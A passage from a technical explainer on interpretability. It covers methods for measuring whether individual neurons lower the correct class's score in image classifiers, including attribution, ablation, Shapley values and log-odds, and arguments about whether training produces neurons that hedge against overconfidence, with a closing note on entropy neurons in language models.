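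The original example suggests that the neuron does not serve to prevent overconfidence. The network was perfectly calibrated both before the neuron was added, when its confidence and accuracy were 50%, and afterwards, when both were 85%. The neuron improved the predictions by adding information, and it raised the average confidence. So a neuron can lower the correct class's score on some images and make the network more accurate without improving calibration. To show that it also prevents overconfidence, an experiment would have to compare confidence with accuracy both when the neuron is active and when it is switched off.

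Evidence against a class can also be wrong. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. When they added such patches to malignant lesions, the network classified none of them correctly. Training it not to treat the patch as evidence for "benign" raised accuracy on these images to 17%, and also training it not to treat the patch as evidence against "malignant" raised accuracy to 43%. Hesse and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, but on these images, counting the patch against "malignant" lowered the correct class's score and caused errors.

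## How to measure a neuron's effect on the correct class

One can measure a neuron's effect on the network's output for an image by comparing that output with what it would have been if the neuron's activation had been different. The common methods obtain this second output in different ways, and their results can differ in sign as well as size.

### Reading the effect from the weights

The simplest method is direct logit attribution, which multiplies a neuron's activation by its output weight to each class. This is exact for a neuron in the final features, because the last linear layer only adds up these products. But a neuron that contributes equally to every class will still seem to matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) suggests shifting the logits so they average zero, which removes most of this problem.

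Layer normalisation, which Vision Transformers apply just before the last linear layer, makes direct logit attribution inexact. It divides each image's features by their own standard deviation, so a neuron that feeds into it changes the logits both through its weights and by changing the divisor, which direct logit attribution treats as a constant. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional classifiers, does not cause this problem, because after training it rescales activations by fixed numbers that can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

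Suppose the correct class is "cat", and the scores for cat, dog and fox are 8, 2 and 0 before division by the standard deviation, which is 2. The logits are then 4, 1 and 0, and "cat" gets a probability of 93.6%. A neuron supplies 1 of the 8 points for "cat", so direct logit attribution gives it +0.5 for that class. Removing the neuron would also reduce the standard deviation to 1.6. The logits would then be 7/1.6, 2/1.6 and 0, and "cat" would get 94.6%. The neuron therefore slightly lowers the correct class's probability even though its attribution is positive.

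Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the size of such errors in the language model GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output just before the final normalisation, recomputed the logit of the correct next token, and compared the change with the head's direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 passages of text, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they briefly retrained the model with fixed divisors in place of layer normalisation, the error fell to zero. A single neuron usually changes the standard deviation less than a whole attention head does, so the error for neurons in a Vision Transformer may well be smaller. Recomputing the normalisation without the neuron avoids the error.

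### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution leaves out the effects a neuron has through other neurons. Suppose neuron A responds to cats' ears and adds 3 to the cat logit through a skip connection, which carries a layer's output past the layers that follow. Neuron B, in one of those layers, receives A's output and lowers the cat logit by 1 whenever A fires. Switching A off also stops B from firing, so the cat logit falls by only 2. A's direct effect is +3 and its total effect is +2.

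Ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation and runs the rest of the network again, measures the neuron's total effect but not how that effect reaches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary ablation does not distinguish a component that passes on another component's signal from one that takes that signal as input and boosts or cancels its effect on the output. Path patching does distinguish them, because it changes the signal along one connection at a time. An inhibition neuron that corrects an overconfident earlier neuron would be the second kind, so this distinction matters for finding one.

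Ablating thousands of neurons one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate each neuron's effect from the slope of the output with respect to its activation. The quickest estimate multiplies the activation by the slope at that activation. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) used both methods on image classifiers in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, but they took the absolute value of the quickest estimate, which discards the sign needed to identify inhibition neurons.

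In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to the channels of ResNet-50 and kept the sign of each contribution. They usually measured contributions to the highest logit, which belongs to the wrong class when the network makes a mistake, so measuring effects on the correct class would require using its log-odds instead. They found that in early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tend to have large negative ones elsewhere. Summing over the image can therefore give a total near zero for a channel that strongly affects the output.

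### What replaces the activation

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the sign of the measured effect. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of images, and resample ablation uses its activation on another random image.

A final feature's effect on a logit is its weight times the difference between its actual activation and the value that replaces it in the ablation. For example, a neuron in the final features might have a weight of −1 to "cat" and no weight to the other classes, with an activation of 1.5 on a cat photograph and an average activation of 2 over all images. Zero ablation gives −1 × (1.5 − 0) = −1.5, so the neuron appears to lower the cat logit by 1.5. Mean ablation gives −1 × (1.5 − 2) = +0.5, so the neuron appears to raise the logit by 0.5.

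For resample ablation, suppose the activation is 0 on half of all images and 4 on the other half. In the table, the original image has logits 4, 1 and 0.

| Replacement | Activation used | Cat logit | Probability of "cat" | Neuron's effect on cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4 | 93.6% | |
| Zero | 0 | 5.5 | 98.5% | −1.5 |
| Mean | 2 | 3.5 | 89.9% | +0.5 |
| Resampled (half the draws) | 0 | 5.5 | 98.5% | −1.5 |
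| Resampled (other half) | 4 | 1.5 | 54.7% | +2.5 |

On average, resampling has the same effect on the logit as mean ablation, +0.5, but a larger effect on the probability. The average probability under resampling is 76.6%, so the neuron seems to add 17 percentage points, compared with 4 under mean ablation. This is because the probability falls much more when the logit drops by 2.5 than it rises when the logit increases by 1.5.

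These results measure different things. Zero ablation shows the effect of the neuron's firing compared with not firing, so it includes any constant effect the neuron has on every image. Mean ablation removes that constant effect and shows whether the neuron responds differently to cats than to pictures in general. Resample ablation tests the same thing but uses only activations that actually occur. The mean may never occur. In the example, no image in the collection gives an activation of 2. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a similar objection to explaining a model's output by comparing it with the average output, since there may be no case with the average output.

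The overall mean is also a poor comparison if the neuron's activation is high on pictures that nobody would confuse with cats. Suppose it fires strongly on lorries but averages only 0.5 on dogs and foxes. Compared with its average on dogs and foxes, the neuron lowers the cat logit by 1 on the cat photograph. This comparison is more useful than the overall mean for testing the overconfidence hypothesis, because the confident errors that such a neuron might prevent would mostly involve animals that look like cats. Work on explaining models by their input features reaches a similar conclusion. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the reference cases should be chosen to match the question, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) notes that a feature's negative contribution is negative only relative to the chosen background data.

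### When ablation adds false evidence

Replacing an activation removes the information it carried, but it can also give the rest of the network false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing.

The detector of Leonberger faces described earlier, which fires on 80% of Leonbergers and 10% of Border Collies, shows how large spoofing can be. On a picture where it fires, zero ablation raises the probability of "Border Collie" from 11% to 82%. Without the detector, the network would give 50%. The rise from 50% to 82% happens because zero signals that the picture contains no Leonberger face.

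If the detector is a final feature whose activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its mean is 0.45, and mean ablation gives 47%. A replacement value of 0.42 gives exactly 50%. Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for such a value, the constant that keeps the ablated network's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the original ones. They tested it in GPT-2 Small on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. For the median component, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resample ablation. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the effect that the other methods measure.

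Their loss penalises any departure from the original predictions, so it measures a neuron's importance, not the direction of its effect. One could still use their constant and measure the change in the correct class's log-odds. Choosing the constant by minimising the loss on labelled cat photographs alone would fail for a neuron with a negative weight to "cat", because a lower constant would always give a lower loss and the search would never end.

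The evidence on which replacement damages image classifiers least is mixed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that replacing growing numbers of channels with their mean activations hurt the accuracy of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 more than replacing them with zero, possibly because ReLUs often output zero and later layers have therefore often received it during training. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the attention neurons in a Vision Transformer. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80% to about 49% with either zero or mean ablation, and to 39% when the replacement activations came from images of random pixels. Both experiments removed many neurons at once and measured accuracy, so they do not show which method gives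 the right sign for a single neuron's effect.

Using unnatural inputs can give a neuron's measured effect the wrong sign. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on working out which of two people received something. One attention head helps by signalling that a name has already appeared. When they corrupted the sentences with random noise and then restored the head's original output, the head appeared to harm the answer. It did not when they swapped one name for another instead. For an image classifier, the equivalent of swapping names would be taking the replacement activation from a real photograph, ideally one of a similar scene with a different animal.

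### Sharing out an effect between neurons

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss an effect that two neurons have in common. Suppose that neuron C adds 2 to the cat logit when its activation is 1, and that A and B both suppress it:

c = max(0, 1 − a − b)

On a cat photograph, A and B each have an activation of 1, so C is inactive and the cat logit is 4. Setting either A or B to zero changes nothing because the other still suppresses C. Setting both to zero activates C, and the cat logit rises to 6. A and B together therefore lower the cat logit by 2, but ablating them one at a time shows no effect for either. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with backup components in language models, which take over when another component fails.

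Ablation can also err in the opposite direction, by overstating the combined effect. If a neuron lowers the cat logit by 2 only when A and B both fire, ablating either A or B removes the whole effect. Ablation then assigns −2 to each, for a total of −4, which is twice what A and B do together.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging a neuron's effect over all sets of other neurons. Let v(S) be the network's score, such as the correct class's logit or log-odds, when the neurons in the set S work normally and all the others are ablated. With n neurons in total, the Shapley value of neuron j is

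φ_j = (1/n) · Σ_S [v(S with j added) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of neurons that does not contain j, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. An equivalent procedure is to ablate every neuron, restore them one at a time in random order, and average the change in the score when j is restored.

For A in the first example, S is either empty or contains only B. The score is 6 with neither neuron and 4 with A, B or both. This gives

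φ_A = ½ · [(4 − 6) + (4 − 4)] = −1

B also gets −1, and together they account for the whole drop of 2. In the second example, where both neurons have to fire, each again gets −1.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this measure to the channels of image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou chose it because it is the only way of dividing up the score that meets all of their conditions: a neuron that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and a neuron's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each. Because of the last condition, one can calculate values for single images and then average them over a class.

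The number of sets doubles with each additional neuron, so calculating exact values is impossible for a network like Inception-v3, which had 17,216 channels in the Neuron Shapley experiments. Neuron Shapley instead sampled random orders for removing channels, skipped the stages at which too few channels remained for the network to work, and concentrated on channels that might be among the 100 with the highest values. On a smaller network, this focused sampling reduced the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most channels. Because the method looks for the highest values, a search for inhibition neurons would have to reverse the sign of the score.

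Integrated gradients approximates the Shapley value with less computation. In the first example, as the activations of A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the slope of the cat logit with respect to each is −2 until they reach 0.5. After that, C outputs zero, so the slope is zero. The average slope is −1, the same as the Shapley value. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the slope at the actual activations gives zero, the same wrong answer as ablating one neuron.

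The Shapley value still depends on the replacement value. The neuron with a weight of −1 has the same effect on the cat logit whatever the other neurons do, so its Shapley value is −1.5 with zero as the replacement and +0.5 with the mean. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that such choices make the Shapley value's claim to uniqueness meaningless, because different versions give very different results for the same model (*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, 2019). Ghorbani and Zou used the mean and considered sets of neurons from the whole network, whereas Khakzar and colleagues used zero and considered only sets from the same layer.

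The average also gives weight to networks with most of their neurons missing. Suppose that A lowers the cat logit by 1 when B is working and raises it by 1 when B is ablated. If these are the only two neurons, A's Shapley value is zero. But B is always working in the trained network, so A lowers the correct class's logit there. Ablating one neuron is the better test of what it does in the trained network, and the Shapley value is more useful for dividing up an effect that several neurons produce together.

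### Log-odds and probabilities

Because softmax saturates, a given change in the log-odds of the correct class changes its probability much less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

| Probability before | Probability after lowering the log-odds by 1 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | −0.2 |
| 93.6% | 84.4% | −9.2 |
| 50% | 26.9% | −23.1 |
| 1% | 0.4% | −0.6 |

If one averages changes in probability over many images, the uncertain images therefore dominate the result.

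Zhang and Nanda found that measuring the correct answer's probability can hide components that lower it, because a probability near zero has little room to fall. Earlier work had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 Small that clearly harm its performance on the task with names. Zhang and Nanda restored each head's normal output in a run on corrupted sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The correct name had a probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 2.2 points and missed the cutoff of 2.7. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits detected both heads. When a stronger corruption reduced the starting probability to 0.05%, measuring the probability detected neither.

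A change in log-odds can also be interpreted as evidence. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) use the weight of evidence, which is how much an observation should change the log-odds of a hypothesis. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the Leonberger detector fires, the weight of evidence for "Border Collie" is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. If the detector lowered the log-odds of "Border Collie" by 3, that would be more than the evidence justifies. Applying this test to a real network would require estimating the two rates among images that the rest of the network cannot distinguish, because the effects of other neurons may already include some of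 the same evidence.

Probabilities are still worth reporting because calibration depends on them. Accuracy, which Ghorbani and Zou used for Inception-v3, is a poor substitute for either measure because it doesn't change when confidence falls but the predicted class stays the same.

### Images the network gets right and wrong

An average over all images of a class can hide opposite effects. Suppose a neuron raises the log-odds of "cat" by 0.5 on 90 cat photographs that the network classifies correctly, and lowers the log-odds by 3 on 10 that it misclassifies. The average effect over all 100 photographs is +0.15.

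Ablation is also harder to interpret on images that the network misclassifies. Damaging a network often makes its predictions less certain, which moves probability from the leading class to the others. On a misclassified image, this can raise the correct class's probability, as in the earlier example of halving all the logits. Ablating a generally useful neuron can therefore make it look like an inhibition neuron. Checking the logits of the correct class and its main rivals separately helps to detect this. If most of the increase comes from a fall in the leading class's logit, the ablation may only have made the network less certain.

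Splitting the images by outcome introduces its own bias, because detectors of rival classes, like the Leonberger detector, fire disproportionately on images the network misclassifies. The results for the two groups should therefore accompany the result for the whole class, and all three should be compared with the results expected by chance.

Testing the overconfidence hypothesis also requires measuring the neuron's effect on images of other classes, such as dogs and foxes, that the network tends to misclassify as cats. If the neuron prevents confident errors, ablating it should make the network more confident in "cat" on those images. If ablation raises that confidence only on real cats, the neuron lowers the correct class without preventing these errors.

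## Why training might produce such neurons

The argument that training would produce inhibition neurons to limit overconfidence, called the calibration argument here, has four premises:

1. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily.
2. Some training images are ambiguous, so the network can't reliably tell which class is correct.
3. A hidden unit can detect that an image is ambiguous.
4. Lowering the leading class on ambiguous images reduces the average loss.

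If all four conditions hold, gradient descent should strengthen a unit that fires on ambiguous images and lowers the leading class's score. On many of those images, the leading class is the correct one.

### The arithmetic of hedging

Suppose a network with two classes, cat and dog, favours "cat" on a group of blurry photographs, 70% of which show cats.

| Confidence in "cat" | Loss on the cats (70%) | Loss on the dogs (30%) | Average loss |
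|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |

Reducing the confidence from 99% to 70% increases the loss by 0.347 on each of the 70% of images where "cat" is right, and decreases it by 3.401 on each of the 30% where "cat" is wrong. The average loss falls by more than half. Hedging means accepting a slightly higher loss on right answers in order to get a much lower loss on confident errors. Here, it lowers the average loss only if "cat" is right less than about 91% of the time.

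The slope of the loss explains why gradient descent would make this change. The slope with respect to the cat logit is p_cat − 1 on a cat and p_cat on a dog, so it averages p_cat − 0.7 over the group. At 99% confidence this average is +0.29, so gradient descent lowers the cat logit until the confidence reaches 70%. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out that these slopes always lie between −1 and 1. A dog that the network calls a cat with 99% confidence has a slope of 0.99, close to the maximum, while a cat at the same confidence has a slope of −0.01.

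Losses other than cross-entropy also reward hedging. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) studies proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Squared error is one of them, and in the example it falls from 0.294 to 0.210. Cross-entropy differs in that its penalty for a single error has no upper limit.

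To make this correction, a unit would have to lower the log-odds of "cat" by 3.75. It would count as an inhibition neuron on blurry photographs of cats, but might not for cats in general, because it would stay inactive on clear photographs.

### What the output weights have to satisfy

For neurons in the final features, one can derive what the output weights must be when training ends. Assume that training minimises the cross-entropy plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ:

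E[−log p_y] + (λ/2) · Σ w_kj²

E stands for the average over the training images, and the sum runs over all the weights in the last layer. Let 1[y=k] be 1 if the image's label is k and 0 otherwise. The slope of the first term with respect to w_kj is E[(p_k − 1[y=k]) · a_j], and the slope of the penalty is λ · w_kj. At an optimum the two add up to zero, so

w_kj = (1/λ) · E[(1[y=k] − p_k) · a_j]

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for any network with a linear last layer. It holds wherever the gradient for that layer is zero, even if the solution is not optimal. Ordinary training tends to stop short of such a point, so they fine-tuned the last layer to reach one exactly.

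The neuron's weight for class k is negative if the network's average probability for class k exceeds the class's frequency, with each image counted in proportion to the neuron's activation. The negative weight reduces the overprediction of class k where the neuron fires, but weight decay stops it from removing all of it.

Suppose the blurry photographs make up 1% of the training set and a neuron has an activation of 1 on them and 0 elsewhere. Without the neuron, the network assigns "cat" a probability of 99% on each. With λ = 0.0005 and the rest of the network held fixed, the equation gives the neuron a weight of about −1.66 to "cat" and +1.66 to "dog". These weights lower the probability of "cat" to 78%, which is still above the ideal 70%. If the blurry photographs made up 10% of the training set, it would fall to 71%. Weight decay therefore leaves more overconfidence on rare kinds of ambiguous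 image than on common ones.

### Ordinary discrimination meets the same condition

Ordinary detectors of other classes satisfy the same equation, so a negative weight does not show that a neuron reduces overconfidence by lowering the correct class. A neuron that fires only on dogs' snouts never fires on a picture labeled "cat", so its weight to "cat" is −(1/λ) · E[p_cat · a_j]. This is negative because softmax never gives a class exactly zero probability. Here "overpredicted" means only that the network still gives "cat" some probability on pictures of dogs.

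The same applies to detectors that sometimes fire on the correct class. When the Leonberger detector in the earlier example fires, one dog in nine is a Border Collie. The equation gives the detector a negative weight to "Border Collie" whenever the network's average probability for that breed on those pictures is above 11%. Without the detector, the network gave both breeds 50% and was perfectly calibrated, but it overpredicted Border Collies on the pictures with Leonberger faces. A calibrated network can overpredict a class on some images if it underpredicts that class on others to which it assigns the same confidence.

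Yeh and colleagues also substitute the equation back into the last layer, which turns each logit into a sum over the training images. Training images that resemble the new picture raise the logit of their own class and lower the logits of the others. They call the ones that lower a logit inhibitory, so in their paper the word refers to training images rather than neurons. In one of their examples, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes next to other animals and were labeled as the other animal. The network had apparently learned that antelope-like features often come with a different label. The equation doesn't show whether this is hedging or a correct rule about how people label pictures with two animals in them.

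### A network that fits every label has nothing to hedge against

The premise that some images are ambiguous has to hold for the training set, since only training images affect the weights. Ambiguous images do exist, and Penso describes physicians who disagree about the diagnosis of the same medical image. But Penso also notes that deep networks can memorise entire datasets. If a network memorises which of the blurry photographs are dogs, its "cat" predictions during training are right every time instead of 70% of the time, so the best confidence is as close to 100% as possible.

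Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyzed linear classifiers trained without weight decay. If some set of weights classifies every training image correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the size of the weights, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and the gap between the correct logit and the other logits grows without limit on every training image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late phase of such training as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with their direction changing only slowly.

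Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

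The validation loss more than doubled while the network became more accurate, because the larger weights made its remaining errors more confident. A hedging unit would have reduced this loss, but gradient descent never used the validation images.

Such a unit might still form early, since the training error in this experiment was still 4% after 50 epochs. The theory suggests that the unit would then lose influence, because the final direction of a linear classifier's weights does not depend on their starting values. However, the weights approach that direction very slowly, so the unit could have a measurable effect when training stops.

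Fitting every label removes the need to hedge, but the network can still have negative weights. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the widest margin between the classes, and a neuron that distinguishes Leonbergers from Border Collies can have a negative weight in that direction. Weight decay keeps the weights finite, and the equation above applies even to a network that makes no training errors. The network then slightly underpredicts every correct class and slightly overpredicts every wrong one. A neuron that fires mostly on Leonbergers and occasionally on Border Collies still gets a negative weight to "Border Collie" if the overprediction of that class on Leonbergers outweighs its underprediction on Border Collies.

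### Can a neuron detect ambiguity?

A hidden unit can reduce overconfidence only if it can detect a sign that the network is likely to be wrong. Blur is an easy sign to detect. Other images are difficult because they closely resemble the wrong class, and they may contain no other sign of a problem.

Liang and colleagues tested a related idea, though not on neurons. In their Vision Transformers, each layer draws on the outputs of several earlier layers, and they measured how widely it spread its attention among them. They then tested whether this spread helped predict if the network's answer was correct, once its confidence was known. Across 24 trained networks, the spread did not improve predictions, and adding it to confidence raised the loss by 0.0013. The method was not very sensitive, as it recovered only 24% to 59% of an artificial effect worth 0.010 that they added to the data.

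This result is only weak evidence against the calibration argument. If a network had a neuron that detected ambiguity and lowered the leading class, its confidence would already reflect that ambiguity. A test that holds confidence fixed would therefore find nothing more, whether or not such a neuron existed. Testing for the neuron would require looking for the signal inside the network before it reaches the logits, then removing it and checking whether confidence rises.

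### Smaller weights as a substitute

A network could become less confident without any special unit by shrinking all of its output weights, which acts like temperature scaling. The usual counterargument is that smaller weights cannot adjust confidence separately for each image.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of the images are clear, with the leading class right 99% of the time, and half are ambiguous, with the leading class right 70% of the time. With two classes and the same logits on all the images, the average losses are:

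| Confidence | Clear images | Ambiguous images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on all | 0.056 | 1.389 | 0.722 |
| 84.5% on all (smaller weights) | 0.185 | 0.677 | 0.431 |
| 99% on clear, 70% on ambiguous | 0.056 | 0.611 | 0.333 |

Training can achieve three quarters of the possible reduction by shrinking the weights, but the rest requires a unit that detects the ambiguous images. So the reply is correct, but the incentive for such a unit is much smaller than the original drop from 1.389 to 0.611 suggests.

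A more serious objection is that confidence can vary between images without any inhibition. Fog makes a cat's ears and whiskers harder to see, so the neurons that detect them fire less and the cat logit is lower. The table uses the same logits for clear and ambiguous images, but in a real network the ambiguous images may already have smaller gaps between logits. An inhibition neuron is useful only where the evidence for the leading class remains strong even though that class is often wrong. This might happen with a fox photographed from an odd angle, which activates many of the neurons that support "cat".

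### When does minimising the loss give calibration?

Błasiok and colleagues show that minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Their example has one input number, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The classes overlap between −1 and 1, where the true probability of class 1 is 50%. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss gives class 1 a probability of about 81% just below x = 1, where the true probability is still 50%. A model that always predicted 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

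A hidden unit that fired on inputs between 0 and 1 and lowered the class 1 score there would reduce the loss, even though half of those inputs would belong to class 1. This is the best case for the calibration argument because the classes really overlap, the region of overlap can be identified from the input, and the model without the unit is overconfident there.

Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would lower the loss much. The adjustment can depend only on the predicted probability, such as turning every 90% into 80%, and it can't vary too abruptly as that probability changes. They suggest that deep networks often meet this condition because a few extra layers could carry out any such adjustment, so training would already have made any that lowered the loss. The theorem covers two classes and the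 loss on the whole population rather than on the training set. They think the difference between these two losses explains the overconfident classifiers of 2017, which fitted small datasets exactly.

A network can be calibrated in this sense without a unit that detects ambiguity. In the table above, the network with 84.5% confidence on every image is right on 84.5% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated, and no adjustment based only on the predicted probability can improve it. But its loss is higher than that of the network that treats clear and ambiguous images differently. The incentive for an image-specific unit therefore comes from the lower loss rather than from calibration.

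### If such units exist, why are many classifiers overconfident?

A network could have hedging units and still be overconfident on test images. A network that fits its training set may have too few of them, and weight decay limits their effect on rare kinds of image. The network might be even more overconfident without them.

The last of these explanations makes the hypothesis hard to refute by measuring calibration alone, since any amount of overconfidence is compatible with it. But an experiment could test what it predicts. Removing the supposed hedging units should increase overconfidence on new images, and such units should be weaker or rarer in networks that have reached zero training error.

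### Label noise, augmentation and mixed images

Wrong labels change the incentive only if the network doesn't memorise them. Suppose that 10% of cat pictures are randomly labelled "dog". If the network can't identify the mislabelled ones, the best confidence is 90%, which corresponds to a finite log-odds of 2.2. Because these mistakes don't depend on how a picture looks, the best response is lower confidence on all cat pictures, and an ambiguity detector wouldn't help. Disagreement between physicians, however, tends to concentrate on images that look unclear, so a unit that recognised such images could reduce the loss.

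Data augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping or flipping them. A small crop may show only brown fur, which could belong to a cat or a dog. Since the network sees different crops in each epoch, it can't memorise them as easily as whole images, and some should stay ambiguous throughout training. This makes it more plausible that networks trained with augmentation learn to hedge, although nobody seems to have tested this in single neurons.

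Mixup, which blends images and their labels, gives the clearest incentive to learn such neurons. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the loss is lowest at 70% confidence in "cat", as in the hedging example. The blend also shows a faint second animal. A neuron that detected this animal and lowered the leading class would directly reduce the training loss, even if the network had memorised the original labels.

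How often this happens depends on the settings. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) draws the proportions from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so only about a third of its blends contain more than 10% of the second image. It is also unclear whether a neuron that detects blends would fire on ordinary photographs. Showing that it is an inhibition neuron in the sense used here would require testing it on unmixed images with a single correct class.

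### Label smoothing and confidence penalties

In the version of label smoothing from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture*, with 10 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. Without smoothing, the loss keeps falling however large this gap gets.

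A larger gap now increases the loss. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus a charge on each gap between the correct logit and a rival. With 10 classes, a smoothing of 0.1 and the same gap g to all nine rivals, this gives

loss = log(1 + 9 · exp(−g)) + 0.09 · g

If the rest of the network produced a gap of 8 on a clear picture of a cat, a neuron that lowered the cat logit by 3.5 would shrink the gap to 4.5 and reduce the loss from 0.72 to 0.50, even though the network was in no danger of misclassifying the picture.

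The equation for the output weights changes in the same way, with the target replacing 1[y=k]. A neuron that fires only on cats would then get a negative weight to "cat" if the network gave "cat" an average probability of 95% on the pictures that activate the neuron. With ordinary labels, such a neuron always gets a positive weight.

Real networks do respond to the new targets. *Bag of Tricks* spreads the smoothing over the wrong classes only, which gives a best gap of 9.1 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It compared two ResNets on the validation images, and the one trained with label smoothing had gaps centred on 9.1, with fewer extreme values than the other's. Because the target is the same for every image, smaller weights could account for most of the narrowing, so the result doesn't show that inhibition neurons produced the smaller gaps.

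A confidence penalty acts on the network's predictions rather than the training labels. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract β · H from the loss, where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. For one image with a hard label and equally likely rivals, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each rival's by 1/(β · p_y), where p_y is the confidence in the correct class. With 10 classes and β = 0.1, the best value they found on CIFAR-10, this gap is about 10 and the confidence is 99.96%. With β = 1, their choice for the handwritten digits of MNIST, the gap is 2.1 and the confidence is 48%. The incentive to lower the correct class can therefore be negligible or very strong, depending on β.

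The penalty reduced test error on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 7.04% to 6.77%, when the network was trained without augmentation. With augmentation, neither the penalty nor the other regularisers tested reduced the error. The experiments measured accuracy rather than calibration, so the results do not show whether augmentation had already limited the network's confidence.

Label smoothing also differs from hedging in that it lowers confidence most where the network is least likely to be wrong. With 10 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the best confidence on images where the leading class is always right falls 9 points, from 100% to 91%. Where the leading class is right 70% of the time, it falls only 6 points, from 70% to 64%. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule that, compared with ordinary training,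 label smoothing lowers the leading logit by the smoothing strength times the probability that the leading class is right, minus a constant.

They found signs of this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they used label smoothing, the highest logit was lower for correct predictions than for errors made with equal confidence. Without smoothing, it was roughly the same for both. The smoothed networks were also worse at recognising their own errors. In a test on ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, they kept the most confident 10% of predictions (9,088). The network without smoothing made 168 errors among them, and the one with a smoothing of 0.1 made 470.

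In a network trained with label smoothing, the images on which a neuron acts most strongly can help tell the two causes apart. A neuron that lowers the correct class because of the smoothed targets should act most on clear images that the network classifies correctly, and a hedging neuron on ambiguous images where the leading class is often wrong.

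## Neurons that regulate confidence in language models

Language models provide the best evidence that training can produce neurons that limit a network's confidence. A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is classification with one class per token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Like an image classifier, it ends in a linear layer and a softmax and is trained to minimise cross-entropy loss.

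In 2023, Katz and Belinkov found neurons in GPT-2 models that had unusually large output weights but hardly affected the logits. They speculated that these neurons add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same kind of neuron in their work on universal neurons. They showed that raising the activation of these neurons changed the entropy of the predicted probabilities more than doing the same to other neurons, and therefore named them entropy neurons. How these neurons changed the entropy, and what effect they had on ordinary text, remained unclear.

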